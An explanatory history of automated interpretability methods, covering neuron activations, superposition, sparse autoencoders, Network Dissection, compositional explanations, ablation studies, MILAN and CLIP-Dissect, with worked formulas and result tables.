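# History of automated interpretability, 2017 to 2026

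## What is being explained, and how an explanation can be checked

Automated interpretability is the use of computer programs to describe what the internal parts of a neural network respond to or do, and to check whether the descriptions are right. Engineers build a neural network from layers of simple arithmetic, and a training procedure adjusts its millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good. Anyone who has the finished network can read those numbers, but they come with no description of what they do. Since 2023, most of the programs that write the descriptions have been large language models, which are neural networks themselves.

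Part of the motive for interpretability research is safety. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* argued in 2023 that it might be hard to tell from a model's outputs alone whether the model relies on biased shortcuts or engages in deception. Researchers hope that examining the model's internals would settle such questions.

### Neurons and activations

Each layer of a network takes in a list of numbers and produces a new list. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) calls each entry in these lists a neuron. The entry's value on a particular input is the neuron's activation. The same neuron can have different activations on different inputs, which is why people say that a neuron "fires" on some inputs and not on others.

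A convolutional layer in an image network slides small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a grid of values, one for each location, and researchers usually treat the whole grid as one "unit". To rank pictures by how strongly they activate a unit, researchers can compare the largest value in each picture's grid.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes every token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which contains the neurons. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, write the feed-forward part as

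$$h = f(\tilde h W_1)\, W_2$$

where $\tilde h$ is the list of $d$ numbers that represents the token after attention, $W_1$ expands it to about $4d$ numbers, $f$ is a fixed nonlinear function and $W_2$ brings the result back to $d$ numbers. Neuron $j$ is one of the $4d$ entries in the middle. Its activation is $a_j = f(\tilde h \cdot w_j)$, where $w_j$ is column $j$ of $W_1$, and it counts as firing when $a_j$ is positive. The output is then a sum over neurons, $h = \sum_j a_j v_j$, with $v_j$ the matching row of $W_2$. So the weights $w_j$ determine when the neuron is active, and the weights $v_j$ determine what it adds to the computation when it is. A neuron has one activation per token, so a passage of fifty tokens gives fifty values.

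### Inspection by hand

The practice of reading meaning into neurons is as old as the standard method of training them. Mueller and colleagues trace it to 1986, when Rumelhart and coauthors published the backpropagation algorithm and inspected the weights and activations of their small networks to see what rule each one encoded. Networks soon outgrew that treatment. By the early 2010s the usual shortcut was to run a large set of inputs through the network, keep the few on which one neuron was most active, and look for what they had in common. These are the neuron's top-activating examples. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, put the method in a formula:

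$$x' = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{I}} \langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is a set of images that the network was not trained on, $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations in some layer, and $e_i$ picks out the activation of neuron $i$ from that list.

*Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013) applied the idea to about 10 million image regions, sorting them by the activation of a single unit and displaying the top 16. Some units responded to people or text, while one responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots.

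Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, paid crowd workers to label individual units. A worker saw the 60 image segments that most strongly activated a unit, named their common theme in free text, marked the segments that did not fit, and placed the theme in one of six groups, from simple colors to whole scenes. The task also included three images with strongly negative activations as an attention check, and workers who failed to reject them could not submit it. In each layer, around 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their images.

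Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) did similar work on text networks in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*. They trained networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code, then colored the text by the activation of single cells. One cell's activation started high on each line and decayed until the line break, in effect tracking the line's length. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks or comments. One tracked a quotation for about 230 characters, even though training passed error signals back over only 100.

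Szegedy and colleagues doubted that single neurons were special. They took random directions, which are weighted mixtures of all the neurons in a layer, and collected the images that scored highest along each one. These sets looked about as coherent as the sets for single neurons. If that is right, a coherent set of top images is poor evidence that a neuron is a natural unit of meaning. But they judged the images by eye, and *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) later reported a measurement that counts against their view, in which randomly rotating a network's axes made its units significantly less interpretable. They also wrote that top images explain a neuron's behavior on only a small subset of inputs, and this point has held up better.

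The method also requires a person to examine every neuron. The convolutional layers that Zhou and colleagues worked with have 1,376 units, while GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model that is tiny by later standards, has 307,200 neurons. At five minutes each, examining all the neurons in GPT-2 XL would take one person 25,600 hours, or roughly thirteen years of full-time work.

### Polysemantic neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders

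The unit that fired on dog faces and dots is what Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, call a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated things. Their example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether the three shared some subtle property, they generated images that maximize the neuron's activation. The images contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) had already described a similar neuron, whose generated image was a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub. A short description of such a neuron will leave something out. In large language models, neurons that clearly match one concept seem to be rare, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

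The superposition hypothesis is that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, which is a pattern spread over many neurons, instead of its own neuron. With $d$ neurons, at most $d$ directions can be at right angles to each other. Any further directions overlap with existing ones, so the presence of one concept affects the readings of others. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) explains that the gain in capacity can outweigh this interference when concepts are sparse, meaning that few of them occur in any one input.

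*Toy Models of Superposition* includes a tiny network that represents five concepts with two neurons, and simple arithmetic shows how this could work. Suppose the five concepts' directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. When one concept is present at strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction, $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$ along each neighboring direction, and about $-0.81$ along each of the two far directions. A small threshold removes the 0.31 readings, and setting negative readings to zero removes the others, so only the correct concept is left. If two non-neighboring concepts occur together, each reads $1 - 0.81 = 0.19$, but the absent concept between them reads $0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62$, so the result is wrong. This error matters little if such pairs almost never occur. The same arrangement also produces polysemantic neurons. If one corner lies on the first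 neuron's axis, that neuron is positive for three of the five concepts, the one at that corner and its two neighbors.

Whether superposition really is what makes neurons polysemantic remains in dispute, but the idea gave researchers a reason to look for directions, and the tool they built for it is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network, trained on the activations of the first. In the basic version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as a baseline, an encoder turns a list of activations $x$ into a much longer list $z$, and a decoder rebuilds $x$ from it:

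$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat x = W_{dec} z + b_{pre}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes $\|x - \hat x\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes large or numerous entries in $z$, so most entries are zero on any given input. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one direction in a learned dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and explain them instead of neurons. The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained, on activations of GPT-4, has 16 million features, too many to inspect by hand.

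### Subject model, explainer and scorer

Since 2023, automated interpretability has usually involved three roles, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe in *Automated Interpretability*. The subject model is the network under study. The explainer is a language model that reads passages together with the activations of one neuron or feature and writes a short explanation of what that neuron or feature responds to. The scorer, or simulator, is a language model that sees the explanation but not the activations and tries to predict them. The closer its predictions are to the real values, the higher the explanation scores. In the paper behind OpenAI's announcement, by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), the subject model was GPT-2 XL, and GPT-4 was both explainer and scorer. Later scorers often do a task that takes less compute, such as judging which whole passages activate a feature (detection)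 or which passages have the right tokens marked (fuzzing).

The crowd workers of 2014 each chose a label and judged how well it fitted. Splitting these two roles removes this conflict of interest, but the score then depends on the scorer's abilities as well as on the explanation. Feldhus and Kopf warn that it is hard to know whether a high score reflects a good description or a simulator that is good at matching patterns. Presumably a weak scorer also gives some good explanations low scores.

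### Too broad and too narrow

What makes scoring possible at all is that an explanation implies a prediction: the neuron or feature will be active on inputs that fit the text and inactive on the rest. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, count the two kinds of error separately. Over a set of test inputs,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{inputs that fit and are active}}{\text{inputs that fit}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{inputs that fit and are active}}{\text{inputs that are active}}$$

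An explanation that is too broad has low precision, and one that is too narrow has low recall.

A feature might fire on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", and be active in 10 of 100 test passages. The explanation "the word stop" fits 40 passages, including all 10 active ones. The explanation "stop after don't" fits 6, all of them active, but misses the 4 passages with "won't stop".

| Explanation | Passages that fit | Of these, active | Precision | Recall |
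|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the word stop" | 40 | 10 | 25% | 100% |
| "stop after don't" | 6 | 6 | 100% | 60% |
| "stop after don't or won't" | 10 | 10 | 100% | 100% |

The passage counts are invented, but the feature is modeled on a real neuron. While working with Bills and colleagues, Leo Gao found a "don't stop" neuron in GPT-2 and was the first on that team to notice that the explanations were too broad. EleutherAI, an open research group, later used the version with "don't" and "won't" to illustrate both errors.

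An explanation that is too broad is much harder to catch than one that is too narrow. Every top-activating example of this feature contains "stop", so "the word stop" looks perfect to anyone who reads only those examples. Passages where "stop" occurs but the feature does not activate would reveal the error, but a random sample of ordinary text may contain none. Huang and colleagues describe a similar case, a neuron that fires on "2000" but is explained as "year 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", five random passages have about a 0.5% chance of exposing the mistake. They propose having a language model write test sentences that fit the explanation, then checking whether the neuron fires on them. Gao and colleagues add that the problem worsens as dictionaries grow, because the features become rarer and more specific.

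The same reasoning applies to the crowd-worker figures of 2014. Zhou and colleagues measured the share of a unit's top images that fitted the label. They called this precision, but in the terms above it is recall, measured only over the strongest activations. The procedure would not have caught a label that was too broad.

Precision and recall treat activation as on or off, so a faint response counts as much as a strong one. Comparing predicted and real values by correlation avoids this. To use precision and recall, researchers must also decide which inputs an English phrase covers, and Huang and colleagues point out that even "years between 2000 and 2003" doesn't make clear whether 2000 and 2003 are included.

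### What activates a component and what the component does

An explanation with perfect precision and recall may still not describe how a neuron affects the model's output. OpenAI's announcement gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. It might signal that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might add one to a running count of sentences. Both neurons would have the same top-activating examples and would get the same explanation. In the transformer formula, the explanation describes $w_j$ but not $v_j$. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) calls explanations of what makes a neuron active input-based, and explanations of how its activation affects the model's output output-based.

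Some components make sense only in terms of their effect on the model's output. EleutherAI describes a feature in Pythia, a small open language model, that fires on assorted function words and punctuation with no visible pattern. It makes "her", "she" and "herself" more likely as the next word. An explainer given only the activating passages would have had no basis for explaining the feature.

Claims about effects need a causal test, in which researchers change the activation and watch the output. Mueller and colleagues express the result as an indirect effect,

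$$IE = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2))$$

the difference in some measure $m$ of the output when component $z$ keeps its natural value $z_1$ and when the experimenter sets it to $z_2$. Huang and colleagues use a version that swaps values between two runs. Suppose someone has explained a neuron as representing years, and the model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The experimenter runs the model on "The year after 1990 is", records the neuron's activation, and inserts it into the run about 2023. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 1991. If the answer stays at 2024, the neuron may encode the year without the model using it there, though it is also possible that other neurons carry the same information and make up for the change.

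Researchers changed their view of which of these tests a good explanation must pass several times between 2017 and 2026. The history below follows those changes.

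## 2017 to 2020: matching neurons to a fixed list of concepts

In 2017 a group at MIT automated the labeling of units. Their program compared the places where a unit was active with outlines of objects that people had already drawn and named in large collections of photographs. It then gave the unit the name of the object whose outlines matched best. Until about 2020, this overlap with a human-labeled concept was the usual standard for an automatic explanation.

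### How Network Dissection works

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) built the concept list for *Network Dissection* by merging five image datasets into one, which they named Broden. It has 1,197 labeled visual concepts, ranging from colors and textures to objects and whole scenes. For most concepts, the labels mark individual pixels. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the leg of a black cat is labeled "cat", "leg" and "black".

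The program then does the following for each unit $k$:

1. It runs every Broden image through the network and records the unit's grid of activations.
2. It finds the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of these activations exceed, counting all images and all locations.
3. It enlarges each grid to the size of the image by interpolation, since a late layer may have only 14 by 14 cells.
4. It keeps the pixels where the enlarged grid reaches $T_k$. These form the unit's region, $M_k$.
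5. It compares $M_k$ with the labeled region $L_c$ of every concept $c$.

The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), summed over the images $x$:

$$IoU_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Suppose a unit's region has 200 pixels, a concept's region has 300, and they share 100. Together they cover 200 + 300 − 100 = 400 pixels, so the IoU is 100/400 = 0.25. If they share only 20 pixels, the IoU is 20/480, or about 0.042.

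The concept with the highest IoU becomes the unit's label, and the unit counts as a "detector" for it if the IoU is above 0.04. So the second unit in the example is a detector too, although 90% of its region lies outside the concept and it misses 93% of the concept's pixels. Bau and colleagues scored a whole layer by counting the concepts that had at least one detector, which they called the number of unique detectors.

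IoU improves on the hand labeling of 2014 because it falls when a label is too broad as well as when it is too narrow. A label that is too broad lowers the score because the union includes every labeled pixel where the unit is inactive.

### The 0.04 cut-off

The cut-off has drawn a lot of criticism. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, calls it surprisingly low and notes that Bau and colleagues gave no reason for it. Even the best examples they showed reached only about 0.30. He adds that in one network up to 37 units matched "airplane", which makes it hard to say any one of them represents the concept.

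This is partly due to arithmetic. A unit's region covers only about 0.5% of all pixels. If a concept covers 5% of them, a unit whose region falls entirely inside the concept still scores 0.5/5 = 0.10. A region of that size placed at random would score at most about 0.005 on average, whatever the concept. So 0.04 is at least eight times the chance level, but still far from a good match.

A looser activation threshold would allow higher scores, but it changes the labels. In the journal version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses at the strict threshold, but both matched "brown" at a loose one. Bau and colleagues also report that changing the IoU cut-off changes the number of detectors in every network but leaves the ranking of the networks stable. That is a reasonable defense of using the cut-off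 to compare networks, but it doesn't show whether the label on a particular unit is right.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs...?*, took the unit with the highest IoU for "bus" in each of three networks and measured how well it separated photographs of buses from other photographs. Buses activated these units more on average, but the overlap was large. None of the three met a criterion from 2014 that required 75% of a unit's top images to share a theme. Another unit they studied met it easily, since 59 of its 60 top images showed monarch butterflies. Those 59 were about 5% of the dataset's 1,241 monarch images. At the lower activation threshold that best separated monarchs from other images, over 99% of the images above it showed something other than a monarch.

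This seems to conflict with a result from the MIT group. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes an "airplane" unit with an IoU of 0.09. Used as a classifier on new photographs, the unit reached a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is the average of its accuracy on images with airplanes and its accuracy on images without them.

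The two results are compatible. Only 2 of the 1,000 classes in that photograph collection are airplanes. If the unit detects 85.6% of airplanes and correctly excludes 85.6% of everything else, then 1,000 images, one per class, give about 1.7 correct detections and 144 false ones, so about 99% of its detections are false. Such a unit carries information about airplanes, but "airplane detector" is a misleading name for it.

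### Human raters and rotated axes

Bau and colleagues checked their 2017 labels against human judgment. They used a version of AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5), that was trained to recognize places. Raters saw 15 images for each unit, with the most active patches highlighted, and said whether a phrase described most of the patches. They did not know which phrases came from the program and which came from people. The table gives the share of phrases the raters accepted.

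| Source of the label | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Network Dissection | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

These figures cover only the units for which people had found a valid description, 57 of 96 in conv1 and 194 of 256 in conv5. The program did worst in the early layers, which respond mostly to colors and textures, because Broden has too few concepts of that sort.

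The raters saw only the strongest activations, so the program could be right even when they disagreed with it. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from a network that generates pictures of living rooms. People who saw the top 20 images for one unit labeled it "sofa", but the program labeled it "ceiling" because the unit was active mostly on ceilings over a sample of 1,000 images.

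Szegedy and colleagues had raised a more basic doubt in 2013 about whether single units are any more meaningful than random mixtures of units. The 2017 paper tested this by applying a random rotation $Q$ to the 256 units of conv5, so that each new unit was a weighted mixture of all the old ones. A rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it by multiplying by $Q^T$. But the rotation reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%, and partial rotations reduced it by less.

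For the journal version, the group also retrained the upper layers of the network on top of rotated and unrotated activations. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it, so the task does not require the alignment between concepts and units that training produces.

The experiment also partly addresses the worry about the cut-off. With 1,197 concepts to choose from, a program might find a match for almost any pattern of activity. If that explained most of the labels, the rotated units would have received about as many as the original units.

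Bau and colleagues took the result as evidence that a network's own units are a meaningful way to divide up what it has learned. The result gave researchers a good reason to keep explaining neurons, but it shows only that neurons match human concepts better than random directions do. A carefully chosen set of directions might match them better still, and researchers later used sparse autoencoders to look for one.

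The group also used the number for each layer to compare networks. Deeper architectures had more unique detectors, and networks trained on scenes had more than networks trained on objects. A network trained to add color to gray photographs had almost no units that detected colors, presumably because it never received color as input. Batch normalization, a common technique for speeding up training, considerably lowered the number of detectors while accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%, so the count measures something other than how well a network performs.

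### Logical combinations of concepts

A unit can only receive a label that is on the list. The journal version gives the corner of a room as an example of a concept that Broden lacks, and the leg of a wooden stool as an example of one more specific than any in Broden. If a unit responds to such a concept, the program assigns it either no label or the nearest one.

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the fixed list of concepts but allowed a label to be a formula that joins concepts with AND, OR and NOT. There are too many formulas to try them all, so they used beam search. The program first scores each concept on its own by IoU and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of these with every other concept, keeps the ten highest-scoring results, and repeats this until the formulas contain ten concepts.

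For example, the best single-concept label for one unit in a ResNet-18 network trained on scenes is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The best formula with three concepts reaches 0.12, and the best with ten reaches 0.17. The ten-concept formula includes pitches, courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields, so the unit apparently responds to sports grounds in general. Another unit's formula is "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

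The mean IoU over the layer's 512 units rose from 0.059 to 0.099, a gain of 68%. Some gain was expected, because a search that allows formulas of ten concepts also includes single concepts, and 0.099 is still low. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that beam search may miss the best formula, so the low scores could partly reflect the search. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) objects that the formulas describe only a unit's highest activations, a limit that also applies to Network Dissection.

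Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 units by hand to see whether the formulas made sense. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination and 31% were polysemantic. The formula alone often doesn't show which kind a unit is. For example, the images showed that one unit responds to vertical rails, but Broden has no label for these, so the unit's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which looks like a list of unrelated things.

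Mu and Andreas also used the formulas to predict mistakes. One of their networks classifies whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. A unit in it is active when the second sentence contains "nobody", and its weights favor "contradiction". Given a first sentence about three women preparing a meal, the network correctly classified "The ladies are cooking" as implied. When Mu and Andreas changed this to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the network wrongly output "contradiction".

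They did the same with images. A unit that contributes to the class "clean room" also responds to igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor made the network label the picture "clean room". The trick did not work on other networks. These are selected examples and give no success rate, but predicting the network's output is a harder test of an explanation than overlap.

In the image network, units with a higher IoU tended to be active when the network was right (a correlation of 0.31), but in the sentence network the correlation was −0.60. The concepts for the sentence network were mostly single words and parts of speech, so a unit that matched them well was probably following a shortcut. A high IoU is therefore weak evidence that a unit helps the network.

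### Switching units off

Overlap also leaves open whether the network uses the unit at all. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, raised this problem by setting units to zero one at a time, which researchers call ablation. They compared the damage with each unit's class selectivity,

$$\frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

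where $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's mean activation on its favorite class and $\mu_{-max}$ is its mean on all the others. Selective units turned out to be no more important than the rest. In networks trained on one set of small images, they were less important (a correlation of −0.428). Morcos and colleagues suggested that a network may not need such units to perform well.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that removing a unit can sharply reduce accuracy on some classes while barely changing overall accuracy. When they removed a unit that responds to beds from a network with 365 scene classes, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and 15% on bedrooms. For more than half of the units in conv5, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10%.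 The classes most affected by removing the bed unit were ones where beds matter, although looking for the largest drop among 365 classes will always turn up some large ones.

Freiesleben considers these effects too small to show that a unit represents a concept, and guesses that removing all 37 airplane units would do little harm. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) mentions redundancy between units as another possible reason for small effects. Removing units in groups avoids this problem.

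In 2020 the MIT group removed units from VGG-16, another scene classifier. They ranked the 512 units of its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced the network's ability to recognize ski resorts. The top four had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree. Removing these four lowered accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy over all classes hardly changed. When the group instead removed the other 492 units and kept only the top 20, ski resort accuracy was still 77.7%.

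This makes Freiesleben's guess look doubtful but doesn't refute it, because the group chose the 20 units for the damage they caused and looked at the labels afterwards. Testing a label requires choosing units by label and then seeing what effect they have.

*GAN Dissection* and the 2020 paper both did this with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are trained to produce realistic images. I​n a GAN the units act before the picture exists, so a unit that overlaps with trees in the finished picture may be helping to draw them. A second network labels the objects in each generated picture, which removes the need for human outlines. The effect of a set of units $U$ on a concept $c$ is

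$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)]$$

where $x_i$ is the picture with the units forced on, $x_a$ is the picture with them forced off, and $s_c$ marks the pixels that show $c$.

In a GAN that generates images of churches, the group switched off the 20 units with the highest IoU for "tree". Tree pixels fell by 53.3%, and the walls behind the missing trees appeared in their place. This is good evidence that the labels carry some information about the units' function, but nearly half of the tree pixels did not depend on the units that matched trees best.

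Other results depended on the scene. In pictures of conference rooms, switching off 20 units chosen for their causal effect removed most of the people, curtains or windows, but tables and chairs only shrank. Turning on "door" units added doors to buildings but never to the sky. Even a correct label for a unit therefore does not tell you what it will do in a given place, because later layers can suppress its effect.

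By looking at top images for about ten minutes, a person could use the same method to find 20 units that produced visible flaws. Switching them off improved a standard measure of realism from 43.16 to 27.14 (lower is better), while switching off 20 random units left it almost unchanged at 43.17.

Causal tests did not remove the limits of the fixed list. In the living-room GAN, people agreed on a description for 201 units, but the program had no confident label for 47 of them. One of the 47 responds to the white bars above and below a letterboxed picture, which were not among the labeling network's concepts. Longer lists would have fixed such cases only one at a time. MILAN, discussed in the next section, replaced the list with free-text descriptions. This ruled out using IoU, because nobody had outlined the pixels for every possible phrase. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) found in *CoSy*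 that the methods that followed each used a different measure, with no agreement on what makes an explanation good.

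## 2021 to 2022: describing neurons in open-ended language

In 2022 a group based at MIT released MILAN, a program that writes a short phrase for each neuron in a vision network. It learned from about 60,000 descriptions by crowd workers. The group judged MILAN's phrases by how closely they resembled what people wrote about a neuron's top-activating images, whereas earlier work had required a description to match an outlined object.

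### Concepts missing from the lists

By 2021, researchers inspecting neurons by hand had found many that no list of labeled objects could describe. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) studied CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with text. One of CLIP's neurons responds both to pictures of Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". Describing this neuron using only outlines of spiders in photographs would miss its response to the written word.

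*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022), which introduced MILAN, gives the example of a neuron that is active on grass near animals but not on other grass. Network Dissection's list includes grass and animals, but the logical formulas of Mu and Andreas can't combine them to describe this neuron, because their AND works pixel by pixel and hardly any pixel shows both grass and an animal.

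### How MILAN chooses a description

Hernandez and colleagues first collected human descriptions for about 20,000 neurons in seven vision models, including image classifiers and generators. For each neuron, they took the 15 images that activated it most and highlighted the regions where its activation was in the top 1%. Three crowd workers each wrote a sentence summarizing what the highlighted regions showed. Workers earned 8 cents per description, or roughly $4,800 in total.

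They used the data to train two models. The first is a captioning model that takes all 15 images at once and gives most weight to the highlighted regions. It estimates $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person who sees the set of regions $E$ would write the description $d$. The second is a small language model trained only on the text of the descriptions. It estimates $p(d)$, the probability that a person would write $d$ regardless of the neuron.

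MILAN picks the description that maximizes

$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d), \qquad \lambda = 0.2$$

The first term favors descriptions that fit the images, and the second favors descriptions that people rarely use for other neurons. With $\lambda = 1$, the formula is the pointwise mutual information between the description and the regions, which measures how much more likely the description becomes once the regions are known.

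Suppose a neuron responds to text on screens. The table compares three candidate descriptions, with invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

| Description | $p(d \mid E)$ | $p(d)$ | Score, $\lambda = 0$ | Score, $\lambda = 0.2$ | Score, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "text" | 0.20 | 0.10 | **−1.61** | −1.15 | 0.69 |
| "text on screens" | 0.15 | 0.002 | −1.90 | **−0.65** | 4.32 |
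| "screen texts lettering" | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 | −9.21 | −5.99 | **6.91** |

Ordinary captioning, where $\lambda = 0$, picks "text", which is accurate but generic. The more specific phrase scores highest at $\lambda = 0.2$, and the garbled phrase scores highest at $\lambda = 1$ because almost nobody would write it. Hernandez and colleagues chose a small $\lambda$ because a full-weight second term penalizes common words such as "the" and tends to produce disfluent text. To guard against this further, MILAN considers only 50 candidates, all of which the captioning model already assigns high probability.

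The rule makes descriptions more specific, but it doesn't check that the extra detail is correct. It selects "text on screens" because the phrase fits the neuron's top 15 images and is rare. If the neuron also fires on book pages, but slightly too weakly for them to reach the top 15, the description is too narrow and the procedure would not detect this.

### Agreement with human descriptions

To test MILAN, Hernandez and colleagues trained it on all but one of the networks and compared its descriptions of neurons in the remaining network with those written by people. They measured similarity in meaning with BERTScore, which compares how a language model represents the words in two texts. The last column of the table gives the average agreement among people who described the same neuron. ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted mostly by object, and Places365 is one sorted by scene.

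| Held-out network | Compositional explanations | Network Dissection | Captioning alone | MILAN | Between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-152, Places365 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

The mutual-information rule improved the score on every network, though by only 0.01 on the last. On three of the four networks, captioning alone accounts for most of the lead over Network Dissection. The near-zero scores for compositional explanations probably understate how good that method is, since a formula full of ANDs and NOTs doesn't read like a human sentence even when it is accurate.

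MILAN also agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. The two scores may not be fully comparable, because comparing a description with three others can give a higher score than comparing it with one. But a program that has learned the most typical wording could well match each person better than another person would. MILAN's descriptions averaged 2.7 words and used about 1,000 different words, while people's averaged 4.5 and used 4,600. Because people agreed little with each other, their descriptions are also an imprecise standard for judging MILAN.

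Some of MILAN's descriptions were wrong, such as one that called brass instruments noodle dishes. Others were vague, such as "similar color patterns", or described the surroundings instead of the highlighted region. Its description of a polysemantic neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes.

### Auditing and editing networks

Hernandez and colleagues regarded the agreement scores as a sanity check. They thought the real test was whether the descriptions helped people do something useful, and they tried three applications.

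In the first experiment, they labeled every neuron in an ImageNet classifier and then removed neurons in an order based on the wording of their labels. Compared with random removal, accuracy fell faster when they started with neurons whose labels were rich in adjectives or prepositions, and more slowly when they started with neurons whose labels joined dissimilar things, such as "animals, vehicles, and vases". However, adjectives are most common in the labels of early layers, so part of the effect may come from the layer rather than from what the neurons respond to.

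The second application audited 12 classifiers trained on a version of ImageNet in which faces are blurred to protect privacy. The group searched MILAN's labels for words such as "face" and "nose" and inspected the matching neurons by hand. They found 142 neurons that respond to faces, compared with 213 in the same architectures trained on ordinary ImageNet. Blurring therefore reduced the count by only about a third, and a few of the remaining neurons seemed to respond more to female or Asian faces. Because people checked each match, neurons that MILAN wrongly labeled as responding to faces had little effect on the counts, but any face neuron that it labeled as something else would be missing from both.

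For the third, they trained a classifier on ten classes of images, with the correct class name printed in a corner of half the images. It was 58.8% accurate on test images with a random class name in the corner and 69.9% accurate on images without misleading text. MILAN labeled 300 of the 1,024 units examined as responding to text, words or letters. The researchers ranked these 300 by how little each unit affected the network's performance on ordinary validation images, and removed them in that order. Removing 13 units raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 points, a little under half of the accuracy lost to the text. When they ranked all 1,024 units the same way, ignoring MILAN's labels, the gain was less than one point.

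This is a causal test of the labels, which most earlier work on classifiers lacked. The 4.9-point gain somewhat overstates the benefit, because the misleading test images were used to decide when to stop removing units. Choosing the stopping point with validation images alone would have removed 8 units and gained 3.1 points.

### CLIP-Dissect

MILAN still depended on a large set of human descriptions. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removed this requirement by using CLIP for the labels. CLIP has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text, trained so that an image and its caption get similar lists. The similarity between the two lists then measures how well a word fits an image, without anyone having to label it.

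The method has three steps:

1. Compute the similarity between every image $x$ in a large unlabeled collection and every word $t$ in a list. Oikarinen and Weng used the 20,000 most common English words.
2. Run the same images through the subject model and record the neuron's mean activation on each.
3. Give the neuron the word whose similarities best match its activations.

The choice of matching rule in step 3 matters a great deal. Oikarinen and Weng tested their rules on neurons in the output layer of a classifier, where the right answer is known because each neuron stands for one class. With the 1,000 class names as the word list, plain cosine similarity between the two sets of numbers found the correct name for 15.9% of the neurons. A softened version of mutual information found it for 95.0%. This rule scores a word as

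$$\sum_x \log\bigl(1 + m_x\,(p(t \mid x) - 1)\bigr) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

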